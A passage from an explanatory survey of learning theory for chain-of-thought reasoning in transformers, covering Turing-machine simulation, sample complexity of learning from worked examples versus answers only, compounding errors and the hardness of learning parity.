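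One step of the machine may require a full trip around the tape, so t steps on s cells take about ts tokens. A million steps on 1,000 cells take about a billion tokens. A second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), reduces the tokens per step from s to s^c, where c can be any positive number if the network has enough heads and layers. With c = 0.1 and 1,000 cells, each step takes about 2 tokens instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

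For a longer window, only the position encoding has to change, and it follows an explicit formula. Cui, Wei and He still count each window length as a different model. That is reasonable if the window is part of the model. But if the window is the model's memory, enlarging it gives the same model more memory, like adding memory to a laptop.

### Softmax attention with rounded numbers

These proofs use hard attention. Real models use softmax and round their numbers, which would break Merrill and Sabharwal's lookup because the scores for cells 100 and 101 differ by only a few billionths. Moritz Brösamle and Stephan Eckstein solve this problem in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* by storing each position as a binary number across many entries of a vector.

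In binary, position 100 is 1100100 and position 101 is 1100101. If a network stores each digit as 1 or −1, the dot product of 100 with itself is 7, and its dot product with 101 is 5. Any two different positions differ in at least one digit, so a position's dot product with itself is always at least 2 higher than its dot product with any other position, and rounding cannot remove that gap.

In return, the depth and width of the network must grow with the logarithm of the context length. The bits needed per number also grow, but only with the logarithm of that logarithm. By the paper's estimate, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, which is longer than any that could occur in practice. With earlier constructions, rounding can cause errors on short contexts even at 32 bits.

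Their network can also write a segment of the chain, summarize it and continue from the summary alone. Its size then depends on the logarithm of the memory the problem needs, instead of the logarithm of the running time. This is compatible with the finite-automaton result for summaries because that result is about a fixed model, while this network grows slowly as the problem needs more memory.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a depth-first search on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed once the context exceeded a certain length. Larger models did better on long contexts, as the theory suggests. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, although the earlier log-precision theorems suggest it should help.

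### Erasing finished work

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by deleting work that the model no longer needs. The model learns to write three special markers: one before it starts on a subproblem, one between the working and the result, and one after the result. When the model writes the third marker, a fixed rule deletes the markers and the working and keeps the result. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls in a program.

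For example, suppose a model must determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It first sets x₁ to true and works through all the cases that follow. If none succeeds, it keeps only the conclusion that this choice fails, then sets x₁ to false. An ordinary chain would still contain all the failed attempts.

In theory, a fixed transformer with this rule can simulate a Turing machine that takes T steps on S cells by generating roughly T tokens, while keeping at most about S tokens in its context. (The proof uses hard attention and a precision that grows with the input.) The total number of tokens depends on how often the model replaces its text with a summary of the tape. Writing a summary after every step would take about S tokens each time, or TS in total. PENCIL writes one only when the text is about twice as long as the summary that would replace it.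 With 1,000 cells, that means a summary of about 1,000 tokens every 1,000 steps, which only doubles the total.

With a context of polynomial length, such a system can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. An ordinary chain that must fit in a polynomial context can solve only problems in P, which most theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE.

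Yang and colleagues tested this on formulas with ten variables and on Einstein's puzzle, where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each of five houses.

| Problem | Longest context without erasing | With erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a formula | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 |
| The same with "for all" and "there exists" | 151,661 | 649 |
| Einstein's puzzle | 151,192 | 3,335 |

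A transformer with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of new Einstein puzzles when it could erase parts of its chain of thought. Without erasing, the same network solved 25%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five houses. The full chains did not fit into the window, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of running out of space. Both networks learned from texts that spelled out every step of a correct search. Erasing does not reduce the number of tokens the model has to write, which grows exponentially for these problems.

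*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's rule with an external memory, so a model can delete old work and store information outside its context window.

The table compares the simulations of a Turing machine that takes t steps on s cells, ignoring constant factors.

| Simulation | Tokens written | Window | What else has to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | t | t | Precision, with log t |
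| Li and Wang, first paper | ts | s | Nothing |
| Li and Wang, second paper | ts^c | s | Nothing, once c is chosen |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | t | s | Depth and width, with log s; precision, with log log s |
| PENCIL | t | s | Precision, with log s |

### Which texts can a prompt produce?

Finite precision also limits what a model can write. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) studies which texts a model can produce if someone can choose any prompt. The basic argument is that a model which always picks the most probable token gives one output for each prompt, so it cannot produce more different texts than there are prompts.

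Their theorem also covers prompts made of arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Suppose each vector has d entries between −r and r, and the network cannot distinguish values closer together than ε. A prompt of m vectors can then produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ texts of length n, so some of them are out of reach once n exceeds

m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

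For example, if d = 1,000, 2r/ε = 1,000 and V = 50,000, each vector in the prompt can control at most about 640 tokens of output. Each token beyond the limit divides the share of reachable texts by V. Random sampling does not help much, because a text that is unreachable in this sense can never have a probability above 50%.

Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction on models with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. Without changing the weights, they searched for one to five vectors that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. For each number of vectors, the search succeeded up to a certain text length, beyond which success fell off quickly. In the model they report in most detail, that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The models could reproduce longer texts when these came from books than when they were random strings, probably because books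 are more predictable. The theoretical limit, refined to account for how real models use their vectors, was about 5 to 11 times what the researchers achieved.

With a further assumption about precision, the paper proves that a model can produce only a finite number of texts, even if the prompt can be any length. It connects this result to an experiment in which models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and then failed abruptly on longer ones. But with the example numbers above, the limit excludes only texts whose length is a number with more than 3,000 digits, so it cannot explain a failure on strings that fit into the window.

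The counting argument applies to ordinary computers too. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, so they can print at most 2¹⁰⁰ different texts, however long they run. The argument doesn't limit which yes/no questions a model can answer, because those require only two outputs.

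## Can long procedures be learned from worked examples?

So far, the predictors' parameters have been chosen by hand. A training algorithm has to find them from examples, and the most informative examples are complete worked solutions. In the framework of Joshi and colleagues, an unknown next-token predictor from a known class generates a chain of T tokens for each of m random prompts. The learner sees every token in these chains, but its error rate ε on new prompts counts only the final token. The allowed probability of failure is again δ.

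The framework assumes that some rule in the class generated every training chain without error (realizability) and that chains have the same length in training and in use. Most of the theorems below limit the fraction of prompts on which the predictor gets any token of the chain wrong, not just the final one.

### Why length might matter

Learning to predict a single token with error rate at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If a predictor errs on a fraction ε of prompts at each step, the errors may fall on different prompts at different steps, so up to a fraction Tε of chains could contain an error after T steps. In that case, to keep failures below 1% on chains of 1,000 tokens, the predictor would need an error rate of 0.001% per step. By the formula above, that takes about 1,000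 times as many examples as a 1% error rate on a single token.

This drawback is unavoidable in Malach's approach because each step has its own rule. A language model uses the same rule at every step, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives the learner 1,000 pieces of evidence about that rule.

Joshi and colleagues use this to prove a much smaller bound for their learner, which returns any predictor that reproduces every training chain. A predictor that gets more than a fraction ε of chains wrong reproduces m random chains with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The learner can still fail if the class contains so many of these predictors that one of them reproduces all m chains by chance.

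A class with VC dimension d can label k texts in at most about (3k/d)^d different ways. m chains of T tokens contain mT prefixes, so the learner has to rule out at most about (3mT/d)^d different behaviours. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that count, so it is proportional to d log T rather than T. Lengthening the chains from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles log T.

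### Removing the length altogether

In April 2026 Hanneke and colleagues used sample compression to prove that the number of examples need not grow with T. Suppose a learner can pick k of its m chains and build from those k alone a predictor that gets all m right. The learner did not use the other m − k chains to build the predictor, so they serve as a test, and a bad predictor is unlikely to pass a large test. If k does not depend on T, the guarantee does not either. To keep k small, the learner splits each chain into T one-step examples, fits several predictors to small groups of chains and takes the predictors' majority vote.

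The drawback is an extra factor, the dual VC dimension d*. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and predictors swapped, so it is the size of the largest set of predictors for which the inputs can produce every possible pattern of answers. For many natural classes d* is about as large as d, but it can be exponentially larger, up to 2^(d+1), which is 2,048 for d = 10.

Linear predictors avoid this factor. The learner can choose the linear rule that fits the data with the widest margin between the inputs labelled 0 and those labelled 1. For a predictor that reads the last d bits, at most d + 1 examples determine this rule, so they can serve as the compressed sample. The number of chains needed is then proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as for a single token. The single neuron from Magen and colleagues' theorem is a linear predictor, so with a given number of weights it needs no more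 worked examples for chains of a million tokens than for chains of ten, up to a constant factor.

No algorithm can learn to reproduce whole chains if the VC dimension is infinite. Hanneke and colleagues also constructed a class in which the learner can predict the answer without any examples when T is even, but cannot learn to predict it from any number of complete chains when T is odd.

The simplest explanation of why length need not matter comes from a different setting. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a learner that receives one prompt at a time and sees the correct chain after each attempt. Suppose a one-step learner makes at most K mistakes in total, whatever texts it is given, and we use it to write whole chains one token at a time. When a chain is wrong, every token before the first wrong one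 is correct, so the one-step learner made a mistake on a correct prefix. We then give it that one example as a correction. Since it can make at most K such mistakes, at most K chains are ever wrong, regardless of their length.

For linear predictors that read the last d bits, the best possible K is proportional to d². But K is infinite for some simple classes, such as the class of rules that output 1 when a number exceeds some cutoff. An opponent can always choose the next number from the gap where the cutoff might still lie and declare the learner's prediction wrong.

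Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, settled the question in July. For binary tokens, every class with VC dimension d can be learned from about (d + log(1/δ))/ε chains, even if one wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong. This bound is the best possible in general, because learning to write one token already requires as many examples. For larger vocabularies, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels, replaces d. The DS dimension can be larger for whole chains than for single tokens. In one finite class, it is 2 for single tokens and at least 3 for chains. The proof therefore uses a new measure that cannot increase when a predictor writes more tokens.

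Li's learner is impractical because, for each new prompt, it has to go through every combination of chains that rules in the class could produce on the training prompts and the new one.

### Why a vote can beat a single predictor

The obvious method, choosing any predictor that fits all the training chains, does not always reach the optimal rate. Li gives an example that also works with just eight items, named 000 to 111. The class has nine rules. One outputs 0 for every item, and each of the other eight outputs 1 for a different item and 0 for the rest. The VC dimension is 1, and the true rule is the one that always outputs 0.

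Each prompt lists four three-digit binary strings, and the chain gives their labels. Prompt 1 lists the strings whose first digit is 1, prompt 2 those whose second digit is 1, and prompt 3 those whose third digit is 1. The correct chain is always 0000. If the training data contain only prompt 1, five rules still fit, namely the true rule and four rules that each output 1 for one of 000, 001, 010 and 011. A learner that picks one of the five at random fails on prompt 3 with probability 2/5, because prompt 3 includes 001 and 011.

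To be safe, this learner needs examples of nearly all the prompts. With 1,024 items there are ten prompts, each with a chain of 512 tokens, and in general the number of prompts grows with log T. If each prompt is rare, the number of examples needed also grows with log T, even though the VC dimension is still 1.

Now let three learners each pick a rule that fits prompt 1, and let them vote on every token of prompt 3.

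| Item in prompt 3 | Learner A (1 for 001) | Learner B (1 for 011) | Learner C (1 for 010) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learners A and B both get the chain wrong, but at different tokens, so the vote is still correct. Only one of the five remaining rules outputs 1 for any given item, so a vote among many randomly drawn rules would almost always be right on every token.

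*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) proved in November that voting works for every class with a finite VC dimension. The algorithm draws random samples, with repeats, from the training chains, fits one predictor to each sample, and chooses every token by majority vote. For binary tokens this reaches Li's optimal rate, and for larger vocabularies it comes within a factor of the log of the vocabulary size. With δ = 1%, the theorem calls for 18 predictors for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million.

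For each prompt, the proof marks the step where a predictor trained on a random sample is most likely to err, and this mark does not depend on which sample the learner draws. Every predictor in the vote got the marked step right in all of its own training chains, so ordinary one-step theory gives a bound on its error there that does not depend on T. If most predictors are right at the marked step, then most are right at every other step too, though not always the same ones. A single predictor has to be right at all the steps at once, and this requirement can add the extra log T.

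| Result | Examples needed, up to a constant factor | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | (d log T log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | Any predictor that fits every token |
| Hanneke and colleagues, April 2026 | (d d* log(d d*) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | A vote among predictors fitted to a few chains each |
| Doron-Arad and colleagues, 2026 | (K + log(1/δ))/ε | Corrects its first wrong token |
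| Li, July 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | Compares all possible chains |
| Altabaa and colleagues, November 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | A vote among predictors fitted to random samples |

Voting multiplies the computation needed for each token by the number of predictors. Altabaa and colleagues show how to avoid this after training. The ensemble writes chains for about m log(mT) further prompts, which need no worked solutions, and a single predictor learns from those chains. The single predictor's error rate is within a constant factor of the ensemble's.

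The constants in these theorems can be very large. In the proof for the voting algorithm, they multiply to more than 87,000, so the result shows how the number of examples grows but not how many a developer should collect.

### What this means for transformers

With attention, the number of worked examples needed again depends somewhat on length, because a transformer's VC dimension grows with the length of the text. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves bounds for networks with L layers and W parameters that read up to n tokens, counting both prompt and chain. The VC dimension is at most proportional to LW log(nW), and for some such networks it is at least proportional to LW log(nW/L). The number of worked examples needed grows in the same way.

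Text length matters because attention can pick out any one of n positions, and a choice among n positions carries log₂ n bits. Suppose the text lists all 1,024 strings of ten bits. A single parameter can determine which string the network looks up, and so set ten labels at once in any pattern. If the text is about a thousand times longer, one parameter can set twenty. The effect on the total is still small. For a network with 100 million parameters, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises log(nW) by 27%.

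Yang and colleagues also show that teacher forcing is close to the best way for transformers to learn from worked examples. Their learner returns any network that fits every training token, and in the worst case no other method needs substantially fewer examples. Their proof uses a case in which the network writes out a long lookup table as its chain of thought and then reads its answer from the table. The table is the same whichever rule the learner is trying to find, so the intermediate tokens give no information about the rule, and a worked example is no more useful than the answer alone. Worked steps help only to the extent that they depend on the unknown part of the rule.

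These bounds assume hard attention and exact arithmetic. The method does not extend to softmax attention, for which the best upper limit that Yang and colleagues know of grows as a power of n. But a network that stores each of its W parameters in 16 bits has only 2^(16W) possible settings, so Joshi and colleagues' bound for finite classes applies with either kind of attention. By that bound, about (2/ε)(11W + log(1/δ)) chains are enough, whatever their length. For 100 million parameters and 1% error, that is about 220 billion worked examples. The bound holds even for the least favourable rule and mix of prompts, so a typical task may need far fewer. Like the other bounds, it does not limit how long a computer would take to find parameters that fit.

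### Do errors compound?

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that long outputs must fail. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarizes his argument, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, this is 36.8% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the concern that, after the first error, the model bases every later token on corrupted text.

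The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that e is constant, that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them.

**Constant errors.** Training changes the per-token error rate e. By the theorems above, a learner whose class contains the true rule can get 99% of chains entirely right with about the same number of training examples, whether the chains are 1,000 or 5,000 tokens long. If errors were independent, e would have to be about 0.00001 for the 1,000-token chains and 0.000002 for the 5,000-token chains. The learner can reach the lower rate because each longer chain contains five times as much evidence about the rule. This applies only if the training chains are as long as the ones the model will write.

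The error rate also varies within a chain. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text. If only 100 of 1,000 tokens can go wrong, each with probability 0.001, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors to attention that fails to pick out the right token among many similar ones. Its formula matched observed error rates in several cases, including some where researchers had given the model an explicit algorithm. If this explanation is right, the error rate e depends on the task.

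Suppose a model gets 10% of tokens wrong on 1% of prompts and makes no errors on the rest. Its average error per token is 0.001, as in LeCun's example, yet it gets 99% of chains right at both 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on long chains unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

Dependence between errors can also do harm. According to *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, even though the last digit did not depend on the others. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model in which every past error adds to the risk of another. The failure probability at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate without earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect.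 If both are 0.001, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.27% by step 1,000. Nobody has fitted this formula to data. Such effects begin only after the first error, so they make recovery harder but do not change the probability of an error-free chain.

A single wrong token can spoil a running parity, but a system can reduce the risk by repeating each step and taking the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability e = 0.001, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong with probability of about 3e², or three in a million. A procedure of 1,000 steps then succeeds 99.7% of the time, but one of a million steps succeeds only 5% of the time. With five attempts, the error per step falls to about 10e³, or one in a hundred million, and a procedure of a million steps succeeds 99% of the time. The number of attempts per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, like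 the number of predictors in Altabaa and colleagues' vote.

In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model with voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves without an error. With e = 0.001, LeCun's formula gives this a chance of about one in 10^456. Earlier that year, another group had suggested that language models' reasoning collapses on this puzzle beyond a certain size.

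Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move and gave the model the current position and the rule for choosing a move. The run therefore tested whether a model can reliably carry out a known procedure when other software controls the steps. Voting among the attempts would not have corrected a mistake that most of them shared.

### Learning probabilities instead of tokens

The theorems in the table cover rules that always write the same token after the same text. Real models learn probabilities, and training minimizes the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of theirs. The model with the lowest total loss on the tokens therefore also makes the complete texts most probable, and in this sense each text counts as one example,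 however long it is.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024) studied this question in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Foster's team showed that copying with log loss can succeed with a number of examples that does not depend on the length of the task.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) gives a simple error bound for a finite class of models. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from using probabilities that differ from the true ones. With N candidate models and m complete chains, a learner can predict the final token with an expected error of at most log(N + 1)/m. For a million candidates and 1,400 chains, the bound is about 0.01, however long the chains are.

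Infinite classes have no such general guarantee. To reach error ε on chains of T tokens, a learner never needs more examples than one-step learning needs for error ε/T, but it may need that many because small errors in the probabilities add up over the steps. For some classes, learning whole chains takes more than T/ε times as many examples as learning single tokens to the same accuracy, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. A complete chain shows exactly what a deterministic rule does at each step, but only one random draw from a probabilistic rule.

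Some particular classes have better bounds. If the probability of a 1 comes from a weighted sum of the last d tokens, the number of chains needed is roughly proportional to d/ε and grows only logarithmically with T.

### When no model in the class fits

Realizability holds at best approximately for language models, because the human text they learn from was not generated by a transformer. Li leaves learning from noisy chains as an open problem. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues proved in 2025 that when no model in the class fits the data, a broad family of next-token training objectives must produce error, relative to the best model in the class, that grows with the length of the text.

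For example, suppose all chains have 1,000 tokens and the class contains only two models. Model A reproduces 99% of chains perfectly and gets every token wrong in the other 1%. Model B gets exactly one token wrong in every chain.

| | Wrong tokens | Chains with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 100% |

Training to minimize wrong tokens selects model B, which never completes a chain. For chains of T tokens, the selected model can fail almost T times as often as the better one. This conflict would disappear if the class also contained a perfect model, which would produce no wrong tokens and no failed chains.

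The result depends on how one measures error. Altabaa and colleagues cite later work from 2026 that avoids this growth by using the KL divergence between whole texts. Like the log loss, that measure is a sum over tokens, so training optimizes it directly. But someone who needs a long proof or program to be entirely correct cares about the fraction of outputs with no errors.

LeCun's argument is strongest in this situation. Model B's error rate of 0.001 per token comes from the limits of the class, so more data will not reduce it.

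### When correct prefixes teach the wrong rule

Training can also fail even when a suitable model exists. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with a simple planning task, the path-star problem. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point and never meet. The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them.

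For example, suppose one path runs from S through A and B to C, and another from S through D and E to F. If the goal is F, the correct answer is D, E, F. In teacher forcing, the network predicts E from a text that already contains D, and F from a text that already contains E. It can make both predictions by looking up which link leads onward from the last point, without using the goal. Only the first token, D, requires the goal, and the network has to trace the path back from F to find it.

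The network learns the shortcut of following links. It then predicts every token after the first correctly, so those tokens no longer help it learn to trace a path. When it has to write the path by itself, it picks a path at random and follows it without a mistake. With five paths of ten points each, it gets 92% of tokens right under teacher forcing but reaches the goal only 20% of the time.

The network makes its one mistake at the first token, so compounding errors do not explain this failure. The failure is also consistent with the theorems above, because their learners return a predictor that fits every training token, and the shortcut does not fit the first token. As with the parity of a whole string, the network can express a solution, but ordinary training does not find it.

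Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks could learn the task if the training answers gave the path backwards from the goal. Only one link leads back from each point towards the start, so the network can find F, E and D in turn by simple lookups. A worked example that first traced the path back from the goal and then wrote it forwards would also contain only easy steps.

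## What if the training examples show only the answers?

A worked example of the running parity of 1101 gives the learner four easy exercises, one for each token. If the training text shows only the question, 1101=, and the answer, 1, the learner gets one hard exercise instead. Theorists call this end-to-end supervision. The learner can still test a candidate rule by running it for T steps and comparing the last token with the answer. But it can't tell which step caused a wrong answer, and a wrong rule can get a yes/no question right by luck. End-to-end supervision can require more examples, but the bigger problem is usually the extra computing time.

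### How many answers it takes

For a finite class of candidate rules, Joshi and colleagues' bound holds unchanged when the training examples show only the answers, because each rule gives one answer to each prompt, however long its chain. The 220 billion examples that suffice for a network with 100 million 16-bit parameters can therefore be questions and answers without the steps.

Hiding the steps changes the bounds based on the VC dimension d. Joshi and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to dT is enough when the steps are hidden, up to factors that depend on ε and δ. A learner that sees a complete chain knows which T texts the rule acted on. Without the chain, up to 2^T different texts could have followed each prompt, so the learner has to consider the rule's behaviour on about m2^T texts instead of mT. Taking the logarithm, as in the last section, turns 2^T into a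 factor of T.

For some classes, no learner can do better. Joshi and colleagues construct classes in which any learner that sees fewer than dT/2 answers will, for some rule in the class, have an error of at least 25% with probability at least 80%.

Hanneke and colleagues give a simple class with this linear growth. Each rule has a secret infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule writes the next bit of the sequence. Otherwise it writes 0. The VC dimension is only 1. Suppose the secret sequence begins 000101 and T is 3:

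| Prompt | Hidden tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth bits of the sequence. These bits can form any pattern, so two of the answers give no information about the third. With chains of T tokens, there are T such prompts. A worked example for the prompt 000 would show all three bits at once.

Other classes can be learned from fewer answers. Suppose the secret sequence may have ones only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with the whole pattern shifted by any amount. The VC dimension for answers after T steps is the largest number of allowed positions in any stretch of length T, which is √T rounded down. For chains of 10,000 tokens, the VC dimension is 100 instead of 10,000, or 14 if the allowed positions are the powers of two.

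Hanneke and colleagues prove that almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur. For every rate r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), they construct a class whose VC dimension after T steps lies between r(T) and 2r(T). They also prove that no single number assigned to each class, such as its VC dimension, can both determine whether the class's growth is slower than linear and, if so, bound it.

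In some cases, however, the number of answers needed grows more slowly than T. If a one-step learner makes at most K mistakes in total, as in the online setting of the last section, the number grows only with K log T. For linear predictors that read the last d bits, a number of answers proportional to d² is enough for chains of any length, because there are only about 2 to the power d² different predictors.

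These results assume that the learner can find a rule that fits the data, whatever the search costs.

### Why gradient training misses a hidden parity

Learning the parity of a hidden subset of positions takes few examples, as the first section showed for strings of 20 bits. About 8,000 are enough even for 50 bits, where there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets. But finding the subset is hard because a nearly correct guess matches the labels no more often than a completely wrong one. If the true subset is positions 1, 2 and 4, then the parity of positions 1 and 2 matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, because bit 4 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner therefore cannot approach the answer by adding one correct position at a time.

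Gradient training adjusts a network's parameters according to averages over examples. If the labels are written as +1 and −1, the only part of such an average that depends on them is their correlation with some function g of the input. The current network determines g. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squares of g's correlations with all 2⁵⁰ parities add up to at most the average of g². If that average is 1, the mean squared correlation is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, and a typical correlation is at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million.

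An average over m random examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting a signal this small takes about 2⁵⁰ examples. With fewer, the updates look almost the same whichever subset is correct. The problem is much easier if the subset contains only two or three positions, because there are few such subsets to consider.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, cite results of this kind showing that the number of training steps needed to learn the parity of n hidden positions out of 2n grows exponentially with n. They also prove that training a transformer to write the product of two numbers directly takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits. Malach's network, by contrast, learned four-digit multiplication from calculations that spelled out every partial product.

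Gaussian elimination can still find the hidden subset quickly, because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging over them. Parity is therefore hard for methods that average over examples, but showing that learning is hard for every possible algorithm requires a different kind of problem.

### Rules that hide a cipher

Cryptography supplies such problems. Encryption systems such as RSA rely on functions that are easy to compute with a secret key, but nobody knows how to predict them without it. A learner that could predict new values of such a function better than chance from examples would break the system. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this argument in 1994 to show that constant-depth threshold circuits, the kind that define TC0, are hard to learn if RSA is secure.

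Joshi and colleagues extend this to linear predictors that use the same weights at every step. Their circuit simulation from the section on simple predictors needs far too many tokens for a deep circuit, but only polynomially many if the number of layers is fixed. An algorithm that efficiently learned linear predictors from answers alone could therefore also learn these circuits and break the encryption. If the encryption is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the predictors this way, even if it is allowed to be wrong on 49% of inputs.

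| Training examples for a linear predictor that reads d bits | Examples needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chains | Proportional to d | Polynomial |
| Answers only | At most proportional to d² | More than polynomial, if the encryption is secure |

When the training examples show complete chains, each token gives one linear inequality on the weights, and standard linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. Examples that show only the answers still contain enough information, but extracting it would amount to breaking a cipher.

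No one has proved the assumption, and it would be false if P equalled NP. Joshi and colleagues note that a more compact simulation of circuits would allow the result to be proved from weaker assumptions, and Magen and colleagues have since found one. The theorem also concerns a learner that must succeed for every linear rule and every distribution of prompts, including those that encode a cipher, so it does not show that any particular everyday task is hard to learn from answers alone.

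### The globality barrier

To judge a particular task, we need a measure that depends on its data. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called the globality degree. For inputs of length n, it is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give an amount of information about the answer that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. For the parity of k hidden positions out of n, with k at most n/2, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of those bits give no information about the parity.

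The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links between 2n points, which form either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n points each. The network has to decide whether two marked points lie on the same loop. Any n − 1 of the links look statistically the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

Abbe and colleagues chose loops to rule out shortcuts. When they used 24 random links among 24 points instead, a transformer soon got more than 80% right. But it seems to have relied on clues such as how many links a point has, since points with many links are more likely to have a route between them. That clue is missing on a loop, where every point has the same number of links. On loops, the training needed by networks with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters grew rapidly with n, and the smallest network failed from n = 7 onwards, even after about 51 million examples.

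Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove the "only if" half for one variant of the cycle task, in which the input has either one loop or three. The proof assumes random initial weights, attention in both directions and gradient descent on the exact average loss over all inputs.

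A suitable scratchpad (their term for a chain of thought) removes the barrier by dividing the task into steps that each depend on only a few tokens. With the running parity as the scratchpad, the globality degree falls from k to 2. For the cycle task, the scratchpad follows the links from the first marked point:

a > x > q > a; 0

The route has returned to the marked point *a* without meeting the other one, so the answer is 0. To write each new point, the network only has to find the link that leads on from the current point. The globality degree is now 3, and in the experiments a transformer easily learned the task for larger *n*.

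This works only if the training examples show what to write. Abbe and colleagues also considered a network that may write extra tokens but gets feedback only on its final answer. They prove that gradient descent on the average loss over all the scratchpads the network might write still cannot learn the same variant of the cycle task. With space for intermediate steps, the network can express a solution, but that space alone does not help this kind of training find one.

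### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader argument that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, and that any system built in the near future can be at best a decoy.

The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, starts with a source of examples, each pairing a situation with human behaviour in that situation. The task is to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately slightly more often than random choice would, by a margin that may shrink as a power of 1/n.

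The proof uses a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given labelled bit strings, the task is to decide whether a short program predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem, because one could run the method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beats guessing, the first case holds, and otherwise the second. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be too.

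Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that this argument assumes a method that learns from human behaviour, but then applies it to arbitrary labelled strings. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on those strings, because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a record of human chess moves has to follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable sources of data.

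Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would prove something false. Replacing "human-like intelligence" with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, leaves every step of the proof unchanged. The proof would then imply that learning to recognize those pictures is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it well in 2012.

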